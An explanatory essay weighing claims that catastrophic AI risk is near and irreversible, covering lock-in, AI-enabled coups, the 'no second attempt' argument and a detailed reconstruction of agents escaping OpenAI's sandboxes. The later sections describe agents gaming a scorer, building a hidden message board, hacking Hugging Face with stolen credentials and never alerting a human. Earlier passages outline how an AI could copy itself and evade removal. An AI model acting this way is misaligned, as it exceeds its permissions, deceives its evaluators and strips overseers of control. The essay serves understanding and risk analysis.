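# Are catastrophic AI risks still hypothetical? The arguments that they are strategic, near and irreversible, and the case against

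## What is being claimed, and who is claiming it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes harm on the scale of a society or larger, either because people use it to do damage or because they lose control of it. People worried about this before anyone had built such machines. Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, recounts that the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from people. Less than a decade later, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own objectives and that humans would be unable to stop them.

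During 2026, many people who build AI began to describe the danger as practical. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind the Claude and ChatGPT models, called for slower development, and well over a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help make a slowdown possible. President Donald Trump replied that the feared events would not happen. Veiga, writing for the Associated Press, asked how reasonable the fears were and answered, "No one knows." That is fair for the question as a whole, but parts of it have better answers, and finding them requires separating several claims that are often made together.

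### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same system can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about chemistry. California law uses a fixed threshold instead. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, it covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later rounds of training. More models pass that threshold as computing gets cheaper, whereas in ordinary use the standard for a frontier model rises as models improve.

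An AI agent is a model that takes actions through software over many steps to complete a task. A chatbot answers a question and waits, whereas an agent repairing a program will read the code, change it, run the tests, see what failed and try again, without a person approving each step. Companies also run agents in large groups, which the press now calls swarms.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend, and alignment is the work of closing it. A system can be misaligned without being malicious or conscious. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they did so to score higher on a cybersecurity test, although OpenAI's aim was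 to measure their hacking skill.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace an AI system. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes it as a hypothesised risk in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be very expensive or impossible. This is a much stronger condition than misalignment, since a developer who notices a misaligned model can usually retrain it or switch it off. It is also stronger than "going rogue", which Veiga uses for any action beyond the task the AI was given, because operators may still be able to shut down an agent that has gone rogue.

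### How large is a catastrophe?

In this debate, "catastrophic" and "existential" both describe the size of a risk. An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Every existential disaster is a catastrophe, but most catastrophes, including the two world wars, were not existential.

A risk is strategic when it changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens, or the incentives that drive them. *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports an example from OpenAI's chief executive, who said that one person or company could use an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose a worldview on everyone else. That would count as strategic even if nobody died. Incentives can be a strategic problem even before anyone holds such power. If each company expects its rivals to press on, each has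 a reason to do the same, even if its own staff think the pace is dangerous.

Official and scholarly sources differ widely on how many people a catastrophe has to hurt. The lowest threshold is in the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), commonly called SB 53. Under it, a risk is catastrophic if a developer's work on a frontier model could foreseeably and materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The law firm Goodwin (2025) adds that the harm has to come from a single incident. The threshold was more than 100 people in an earlier draft that the California Assembly analysed in committee.

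A bad train crash can kill enough people to meet California's threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the same word for widespread harm "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global social and political order. The two death thresholds differ by a factor of tens of thousands.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead names four "systemic risks", according to Chin: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Its drafters identified such risks by features that include high speed, a tendency to cascade, and effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse. The Californian threshold does not depend on whether recovery is possible. A $2 billion outage that engineers repair within a week could qualify if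 a frontier model helped to cause it. A gradual dependence on AI that nobody could undo probably would not, because no single incident would cause it.

### Four things that "no longer hypothetical" can mean

Someone who says catastrophic AI risk is no longer hypothetical may be making any of four claims, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. AI systems have demonstrated an ingredient of catastrophe. Some ability or tendency that a disaster would require now exists in a real system. A controlled experiment can establish this, or a well-documented incident, provided that outsiders can check the conditions. It matters a good deal, for instance, whether the testers had removed safeguards.
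2. Harm has occurred. This takes actual victims or losses, and also some reason to think that AI made the difference, since criminals and spies managed plenty of damage without it.
3. Catastrophe is likely soon. This is a forecast. It needs a probability, a date, and an account of how the ingredients come together faster than people build defences. No experiment settles it in advance, so a forecaster's past record is one of the few checks available.
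4. Catastrophe would be permanent. Here the evidence concerns the aftermath: who would be left to repair things, with what tools, and what would stop them. The claim could hold for a disaster that is very unlikely, and it could fail for one that is almost certain.

Writers can easily slide from one of these claims to the next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes most of them within a few lines of his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He treats the Hugging Face incident as evidence that agents can already act together as a devoted and misaligned group, which is a claim about an ingredient. He claims very little harm, granting that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. His forecast is more severe. He worries that in 6–12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet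 (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That would exceed California's threshold more than a hundredfold, possibly without killing anyone. "Persistent" is also weaker than "permanent", because a botnet can be extremely difficult to remove and still leave a civilisation able to remove it. The forecast has less support than the incident, which outside researchers investigated. It rests largely on Amodei's own sense of how fast capabilities are growing, and it covers March to September 2027, so nobody can check it yet.

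### From one sentence in 2023 to the warnings of 2026

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to treat the danger of human extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and technology executives signed it, including Amodei and Altman. The statement contained no date, no probability and no claim about the AI systems that existed at the time.

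Others proposed a pause in AI development that year. Amodei now writes that the idea made little sense then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive in significant ways. In his view, studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. His position has changed with the models since then, as his published writing shows.

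On 26 January 2026 he published a long essay called "The Adolescence of Technology". SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him criticising the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for language that reminded him of religion or science fiction, but also saying that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". Semafor reported that he thought disaster was plausible rather than inevitable, and that he had in mind AI seizing power, autocratic states using it for repression, or individuals making biological weapons. Quartz read the essay as mainly describing a strategic problem, in which power grows faster than the institutions meant to contain it.

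Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, points out that Amodei had voiced all of these concerns before, but now used starker language and sometimes shorter timelines. Amodei now expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. Kahn also observes that the essay doubled as marketing, since Anthropic sells itself on safety, but does not suggest that Amodei was insincere. Most usefully, Kahn checks Amodei's forecast from early 2025 that AI would be writing up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. That turned out to be largely true inside Anthropic, while at most other businesses the share was about 20% to 40%. This single case at most weakly suggests that Amodei judges what the technology can do better than how quickly it spreads. The internet-takeover forecast depends on both AI's capability and how well the world defends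 itself, so this record only partly supports it.

The more cautious *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February, drawing on guidance from more than 100 independent experts. According to Veiga's summary, it concluded that AI systems were beginning to show some of the abilities that a loss of control would require, but were not yet good enough at them for one to happen. It also found the likelihood, nature and timing of that risk "unusually ambiguous". The report predates the summer's incidents, so it does not assess them.

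By early June Anthropic was calling for developers to slow or suspend their work, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. More calls followed in July, about a range of dangers. In mid-July more than 200 economists and AI figures urged action on the technology's social and economic disruption, Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief*. The Chinese leader Xi Jinping told a conference that AI must not be allowed to evade human control. OpenAI made its disclosure about Hugging Face a week after the economists' appeal. Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast progress, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and later told a podcast that developers might have to pace their work while society hardened itself against new capabilities.

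On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without halting them completely, so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. These tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, and the signatories were not asking for an immediate stop (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

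An early copy of the letter carried 1,171 names. The count later reached nearly 1,400, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, and the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI also backed the effort as a company, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces its statement.

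The story reached a much wider public on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, 27, announced that he was leaving the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast quantities of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence and can improve itself further. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, but did not call it fake. He said that researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

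Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, put his own estimate above 10% within the next decade, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Leaving such a job, or saying this while still in it, is decent evidence of sincerity. It is much less useful for judging whether 10% is the right number, because neither man derived that figure from anything outsiders could check. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan is a different sort of evidence, because it describes work he leads.

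Amodei published his call to slow down on 12 September, citing the Hugging Face incident and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing. Elon Musk, who owns the rival company xAI, wrote "Dario is right" and, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), pointed to his 2014 post saying that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Within a couple of days, Altman named the two outcomes he most wanted to avoid: humans losing control of AI, and AI concentrating enormous power in one person, company or country.

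Agreement among competitors is some evidence for the warnings, since these people see systems that the public does not, but it is weaker evidence than the number of names suggests, because they were reacting to the same incident and often to one another. Their critics doubt the warnings for different reasons. Some investors see them as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which the leading companies get rules written to suit themselves. Sceptical researchers such as Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University think existential risk gets media attention out of proportion to its likelihood. Trump and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia object to slowing down at all. Trump wants to keep America's lead over China, and the Nvidia chief's advice, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), was to "run as fast as you can".

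## What would make an AI catastrophe irreversible?

An outcome is irreversible when no realistic route to recovery remains. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population and the 1918 influenza pandemic killed 50–100 million people, but neither was irreversible in this sense, because the survivors rebuilt. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses recovery to distinguish catastrophes from existential disasters. Humanity could eventually recover from a catastrophe, even one affecting a tenth of the world's population, but after an existential disaster it could not learn from the mistake and put better safeguards in place.

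It is hard to show that a loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a society's failure to recover by some date does not show that it never will. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to explain why every realistic path to recovery would stay blocked.

They count three outcomes as permanent:

- extinction;
- a collapse in which people survive but can never regain the capacity for a viable civilisation;
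- disempowerment, in which people might be numerous and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, along with any means of getting it back.

Extinction is the clearest case, because nobody would be left to repair anything. It is also the hardest to bring about, and some critics doubt that AI could do it at all. People are widely scattered and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, so a disaster that killed billions could still leave survivors. Extinction would require some further mechanism that reached them. Permanent collapse is also hard to bring about, since survivors would only have to rebuild enough capacity for a viable future, not today's institutions. Grey and Segerie cite earlier work that put the probability of such a collapse extremely low. Disempowerment requires much less destruction, and several of the mechanisms below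 lead to it.

### The chance of catastrophe and the chance of recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki separate how likely a catastrophe is from how likely people are to come through it without permanent loss:

*chance of permanent loss through a catastrophe = chance of the catastrophe × (1 − chance of avoiding permanent loss once it happens)*

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. If recovery succeeds 95% of the time, the chance of permanent loss is 10% × 5%, or 0.5%. If recovery succeeds only half the time, the chance is 10% × 50%, or 5%, which is ten times higher. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous AI agents are but disagree about the risk of extinction, because one has more faith in backups, food stores and working governments.

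"Recovery" here means avoiding all three permanent outcomes. A society that rebuilt its cities under an AI it could never remove would not have recovered. A forecaster cannot calculate the chance of recovery by multiplying the chances of avoiding each outcome unless the outcomes are independent. If each chance is 95%, multiplying gives about 86%. The correct figure would be 95% if the same disasters caused all three outcomes, and 85% if no disaster caused more than one.

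The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whatever the numbers are, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate any. It helps prevent the mistake of thinking that a safety measure has backfired because the recovery rate fell. For example, a measure that mostly stops the milder catastrophes might cut the total chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2% and the chance of permanent loss from 0.5% to 0.4%. The recovery rate among the remaining catastrophes would fall from 95% to 80%, even though both risks had gone down.

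The full sum also needs a separate term for permanent loss without a sudden catastrophe. People might hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for sensible reasons, until the institutions through which they could object or change course no longer worked. One version is a gradual loss of human influence through the economy. The formula above leaves out such futures because they involve no disaster to recover from. Suppose, again with an invented number, that 2% of the futures without a catastrophe end in permanent disempowerment. Futures without a catastrophe make up 90% of the total, so this adds 1.8 percentage points, more than three times the 0.5% in the first example.

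### When switching it off no longer works

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that switching off a dangerous program often works, because operators can disconnect a model that runs on known machines or revoke its permissions. It works less well if the program's activity has spread across several organisations, if essential services depend on the system, or if people and other programs have already acted on its output.

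To become impossible to remove, an AI would have to complete several steps. It would first need to obtain its own files and some computing power outside its operators' control. It would then start copies of itself, so that deleting one left others running. Copies that keep running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for the AI are called a rogue deployment. They would have to defend themselves, perhaps by hiding or by moving whenever someone found them. Finally, they would have to keep the machines they run on working.

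Whether an AI catastrophe is permanent depends more on whether the AI can maintain its hardware than on whether it can copy itself, although copying gets most of the attention. Computers need electricity, cooling and spare parts, all of which people currently supply. Hidden copies of an AI could do expensive damage for years and still disappear once governments were willing to shut down enough data centres. To become impossible to remove, an AI would need to control robots and factories, or keep the help of people it had deceived, paid or made dependent on it.

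No single AI has to be strong enough to do all this. In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) imagines one agent escaping from a lab and copying itself across server farms in one country. Another agent does the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing about the first. People may have time to regain full control between the escapes if they happen six months apart, but may not if they happen within days of each other. With enough such escapes, humans could lose control even if the AI systems were competing with one another.

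### Releases that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Once people have saved copies on their own computers, the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how they use it. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, somebody posted the weights publicly. Meta could ask websites to take them down, but it could not delete the copies that people had already saved.

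Dangerous knowledge has the same property. If an AI system worked out an easy recipe for a contagious weapon and someone published it, no government could make everybody forget it.

This is the most certain form of irreversibility, but on its own it shows little about catastrophe, because releasing a harmless model is just as permanent as releasing a dangerous one. If the model is dangerous, defenders permanently lose the option of containing it, but they may still be able to counter the threat by developing a vaccine or fixing the vulnerable software. In terms of the formula, the release raises the chance of a catastrophe until defences catch up.

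### How AI could keep a regime in power

Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs, such as a regime or a set of values, becomes able to prevent its own replacement. There is no clear case of this in human history. Dictators die, and their heirs may be incompetent or have different goals. Generals and officials have interests of their own, and later generations reinterpret what the founders meant.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they roughly mean AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could remove these causes of decay. A regime could preserve its founding values digitally, as an AI system that acts on them or perhaps even as an emulation of the ruler's brain. Computers can already detect and correct errors when they copy data, so the record need not degrade, and copies stored elsewhere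 would survive a local disaster.

The ruler's death and the choice of a successor would then matter much less, because an identical copy could take over. If something happened that the founders had not foreseen, the regime could restart the preserved original and consult it. It could also staff its ministries, police and army with AI systems that shared its goals and had no private ambitions. The regime could check these systems against the original and replace any whose goals had changed.

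The remaining threat to the institution is outside enemies. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that it starts with overwhelming economic and military strength, for instance because the world's main powers agreed to set it up, and conclude that it could then pursue its aims for at least millions of years.

Their claim is about what the technology would allow, and gives little indication of how likely anyone is to do it. It also depends on two demanding conditions. The regime must have no rival of similar strength, since it can still lose a war to one, or fall behind because its fixed values make it slow to adapt. Its AI must also be well aligned with its makers' goals. Alignment is usually proposed as a cure for AI risk, but here it would help the regime last. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, lists successful alignment to bad values among the routes from an AI-enabled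 coup to totalitarian rule.

### How a small group could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the seizure of power. People who wanted to take over a country have always needed helpers, including soldiers willing to fire and officials willing to carry out orders. If enough of them refuse, the attempt fails. AI that could do their work would remove that check.

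Davidson and colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only the leadership. A company executive could plant a secret loyalty, a hidden goal that makes a model serve one person while appearing to serve its users. If that model helped train its successors, the loyalty might spread into systems the armed forces later adopted. A small group could also keep exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking.

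Many military governments have fallen, so a coup alone does not amount to lock-in. A coup carried out with AI could be harder to reverse, because the AI workforce that replaced reluctant helpers during the takeover would also replace the people most likely to turn against the new regime. Even then, a coup in one country could become permanent for humanity only if the new rulers gained a large enough lead to dominate rival countries, or if something similar happened in every major power.

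The plotters might not stay in charge either. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that they would have to trust AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep it in check at the same time. An attempt to install a human dictator could therefore hand control to a misaligned AI. Davidson and colleagues propose building AI systems that refuse to help with coups, auditing them for secret loyalties, and sharing access to the most powerful ones beyond any small group. These remedies mostly have to be in place before a coup is attempted.

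### The argument that there is no second attempt

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence. In an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they explain why they think humanity could not recover from the first serious failure.

Researchers have to align an AI before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, since a failed test after that point would be fatal. The alignment has to hold once the AI has that power. No earlier test can fully reproduce this situation, because the AI doesn't yet have the option of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to choosing a co-worker, Bob, as dictator of a country after trying him out as mock dictator of a town. If Bob behaves well while the townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, that reveals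 little about what he would do with an army.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it had a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI dumb enough to fall for this differs in an important way from one that could really take over. Researchers might also learn to read an AI's internal states, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how those states change as the AI becomes far more capable. Some people suggest setting several superintelligences to police one another, but that plan would also get its first full test when everyone's life depended on it.

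Yudkowsky develops the point in a 2026 essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. One of his examples is NASA's Viking 1 lander on Mars. Engineers could not repair it in person, so they had designed it to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, including one to undo the mistake, and NASA never regained contact. The example is a good one for AI because the mistake disabled the means of correcting it, and a plan to retrain a misaligned model is likewise only useful while people can still retrain it.

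His other space example is the Mars Observer, which NASA lost contact with in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, then exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics extremely well, but no test on the ground exactly matched those eleven months.

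### Do smaller failures teach enough?

One reply is that less serious failures may come first. A model may cheat on a test long before an agent breaks into a company, and a break-in may come long before anything that threatens a country. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he expected experiments and trial and error to teach them a lot before then. Sam Marks, in a comment that readers quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability*, said that AI systems may start trying to deceive people before they are any good at it.

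Such incidents are warning shots because they do limited damage but reveal a danger that could later do much more. The Hugging Face incident was one, and people could still investigate it and respond.

Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from earlier failures but questions whether they learn enough. France learned a great deal from the First World War and spent heavily on the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders. In 1940 Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where French commanders had expected to have days to respond, and France fell before it could apply the lessons of that attack.

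A reader of the essay replied to this example that Germany also had only one attempt, and its plan worked. This seems right, and it means we can infer from having a single attempt how bad a failure would be, but not how likely it is. Carlsmith points out that drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could contain deadly poison, but people drink it anyway because poison is so unlikely. He also notes that people got the moon landing right the first time, after practising in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real thing.

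So the dispute is about how well lessons from weak AI carry over to strong AI, as another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out. The commenter added that historical analogies cannot settle this. There is some reason for pessimism, because small failures lack the feature that matters most. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, suggested that an AI with a 10% chance of taking over might try anyway if it expected stronger AI systems to come later. Such an attempt would be a valuable warning, but it would reveal much less about an AI that was 95% sure of success.

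There might also never be one decisive moment. Carlsmith thinks people should try to make sure no single AI could ever defeat everyone else, by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. But defending against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligent system to guard the network, and the more the world relies on AI systems to restrain one another, the more it depends on their not joining forces. Restricting their communication could help, although a war or a visible AI rebellion might give many of them a reason to act at the same time without prior agreement. Carlsmith expects that if development continues unabated, some group of AI agents will eventually be capable of a joint takeover, but he does not estimate how likely they would be to attempt one.

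Yudkowsky and Soares have given a good reason not to count on repairing things afterwards, but it doesn't by itself establish their conclusion that everyone would die. Clara Collier, a critical reviewer of their book, wrote in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED* that the book argues current techniques must fail but shows only that they might. She would agree that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high. Jakub Kraus, reviewing the book for Lawfare in December 2025, called its thesis unproven. He thought it left several questions open, including what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI. That is the period in which people would have to learn from smaller failures.

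### Which mechanisms need superhuman AI?

The "no second attempt" argument assumes the most capability, since it requires an AI, or several acting together, that could overpower humanity. A self-sustaining AI population would not have to be brilliant, but it would have to match people at an enormous range of work, including running power stations and making chips. An AI would need far less capability to copy itself to other computers.

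Lock-in requires a regime that no rival can defeat and very large numbers of AI systems about as capable as the officials and soldiers they replace. A coup could succeed with AI that has a narrower range of skills, though Davidson and colleagues consider systems that match or surpass leading experts at tasks such as cyberattack and military planning. People already release model weights, so this requires no further advances.

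*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts scenarios in which almost everyone dies by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals, or AI itself. In its example involving states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a line. One small violation sets off a chain of counterattacks, and leaders who want to stop it look weak to their own citizens. In another example, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen and plans to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip, but negotiations fail.

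Critch and Tsimerman wrote these stories to show how extinction could happen, and gave them no probabilities. The stories assume much better robots than exist today. But in both the automated war and the coup, people supply the intent to kill, and the AI does not have to outwit humanity. Evidence that superintelligence was still decades away would therefore weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument a good deal, but it would do much less to rule out either of these events.

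## Have AI agents already escaped human control?

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents had broken out of their test environment, and OpenAI did not notice for more than a week. That is an escape in the everyday sense, but not a loss of control, because OpenAI was still able to stop the agents once it knew what they were doing. People disagree about how reassuring that is.

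Two detailed accounts of the attack came out on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the attack from the agents' messages and transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

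Both accounts quote from chains of thought, the notes a model writes to itself as it works. Where they describe an agent as believing or wanting something, this mostly means that the agent wrote so in those notes or acted accordingly. Some critics object to such words altogether, but the incident is hard to describe without them.

### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym is a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each one gives an agent a piece of software with a particular flaw and asks it to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI wanted to know how well its models could hack at their best, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for high-risk hacking. It also left out the automatic review in which a second model checks risky actions, and the standing instructions that its products give a model.

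Instead it relied on isolation. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, some with enough computing budget to run for days. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

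The sandboxes were not fully isolated from the internet. Agents sometimes need to install software, so the sandboxes connected to an internal store of software packages, which could go online to fetch new ones.

The exercises were faulty too, because many were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898, and ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30–40% could not be solved using the specified flaw. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer OpenAI let them work, the more likely they were to start probing the sandbox for another way to pass.

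### The warnings OpenAI missed

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it couldn't open. It repeatedly tried and failed to find a way onto the internet, and happened to leave a file in the package store. Four days later another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note there asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own, and by 26 May agents had reached the internet.

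OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May an internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were exchanging messages through the store, but the on-call responders advised that the test could continue. By 4 July the agents had made so many requests that the store broke down. Staff then found that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff took the store offline, fixed the vulnerabilities they knew about and rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of that response did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

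Agents set up a new board the next day. Erasing the old one had not changed the research model, which OpenAI had been training while that board was in use. OpenAI later found that agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, that training had reinforced this, and that the more serious cases had become more common as training continued. This is less reassuring than the missed alarms, because a company can improve its alarms and still not know how to find every behavior a model has learned.

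### How the agents came to cooperate

On the evening of 8 July, one agent concluded that its exercise was impossible and posted a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined in. By 13 July, about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise without solving it. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym, and inferred from it that an automated scorer would inspect the record of their work and fail them if they had not solved the exercise. So they started trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. In fact, OpenAI was not using a scorer of that kind, and the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

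One agent with a large budget acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Other agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own exercises, so that the rest could learn from the results.

This behaviour led Amodei to write of a "fanatically devoted collective". The phrase omits that many of the volunteers had already concluded that the scorer would disqualify them, so they had little left to lose, and the agents recruiting them used this as an argument. One volunteer that still had a very large budget hesitated, then reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps "already near zero" and went ahead. Coordination was also patchy. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, heard nothing and carried on. Agents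 overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

Even so, Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

### What the agents were after

On 10 July an agent found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed on the public internet. Early the next morning it made one of the company's servers return private data. By late afternoon another agent was running its own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined the attack.

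OpenAI found that its agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories. They took less than 13 hours to get from one compromised server to administrator-level access across several computing clusters. On the way, they hijacked a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base. Modal confirmed that the agents had not compromised its own platform.

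The two accounts differ about the motive. OpenAI's technical report mainly describes agents looking for solutions to steal. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could receive several labels:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
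| Obtaining infrastructure or credentials to share | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of them, the scorer seemed to be the main reason. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely, but OpenAI's summary also describes agents that kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag.

This difference affects how dangerous the agents are, because an agent that steals an answer is finished once it has it, whereas these agents were trying to undermine the process that judged them and had no clear point at which to stop. The 66 agents interested in infrastructure and credentials are also worrying, because both are useful for almost any purpose.

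### No agent told a human

The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do. One refused to take part. Another decided against restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, although it kept using stolen credentials. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, a second agent objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get past security, and the first agent dropped the idea. But the agents acted on such objections only occasionally, and this rarely made much difference to the attack.

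A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of these agents did so. Some wrote that reporting was not their task. Others saw no way to report, though they did not look for one, and some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

Hundreds of agents recognised the misconduct and most joined in anyway, which is discouraging for proposals to control powerful AI by having AI systems watch one another. But nobody had asked these agents to act as monitors. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer on a sample of the transcripts, and in these preliminary tests it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A model assigned to look for misconduct may do much better than one that comes across it while trying to pass a test.

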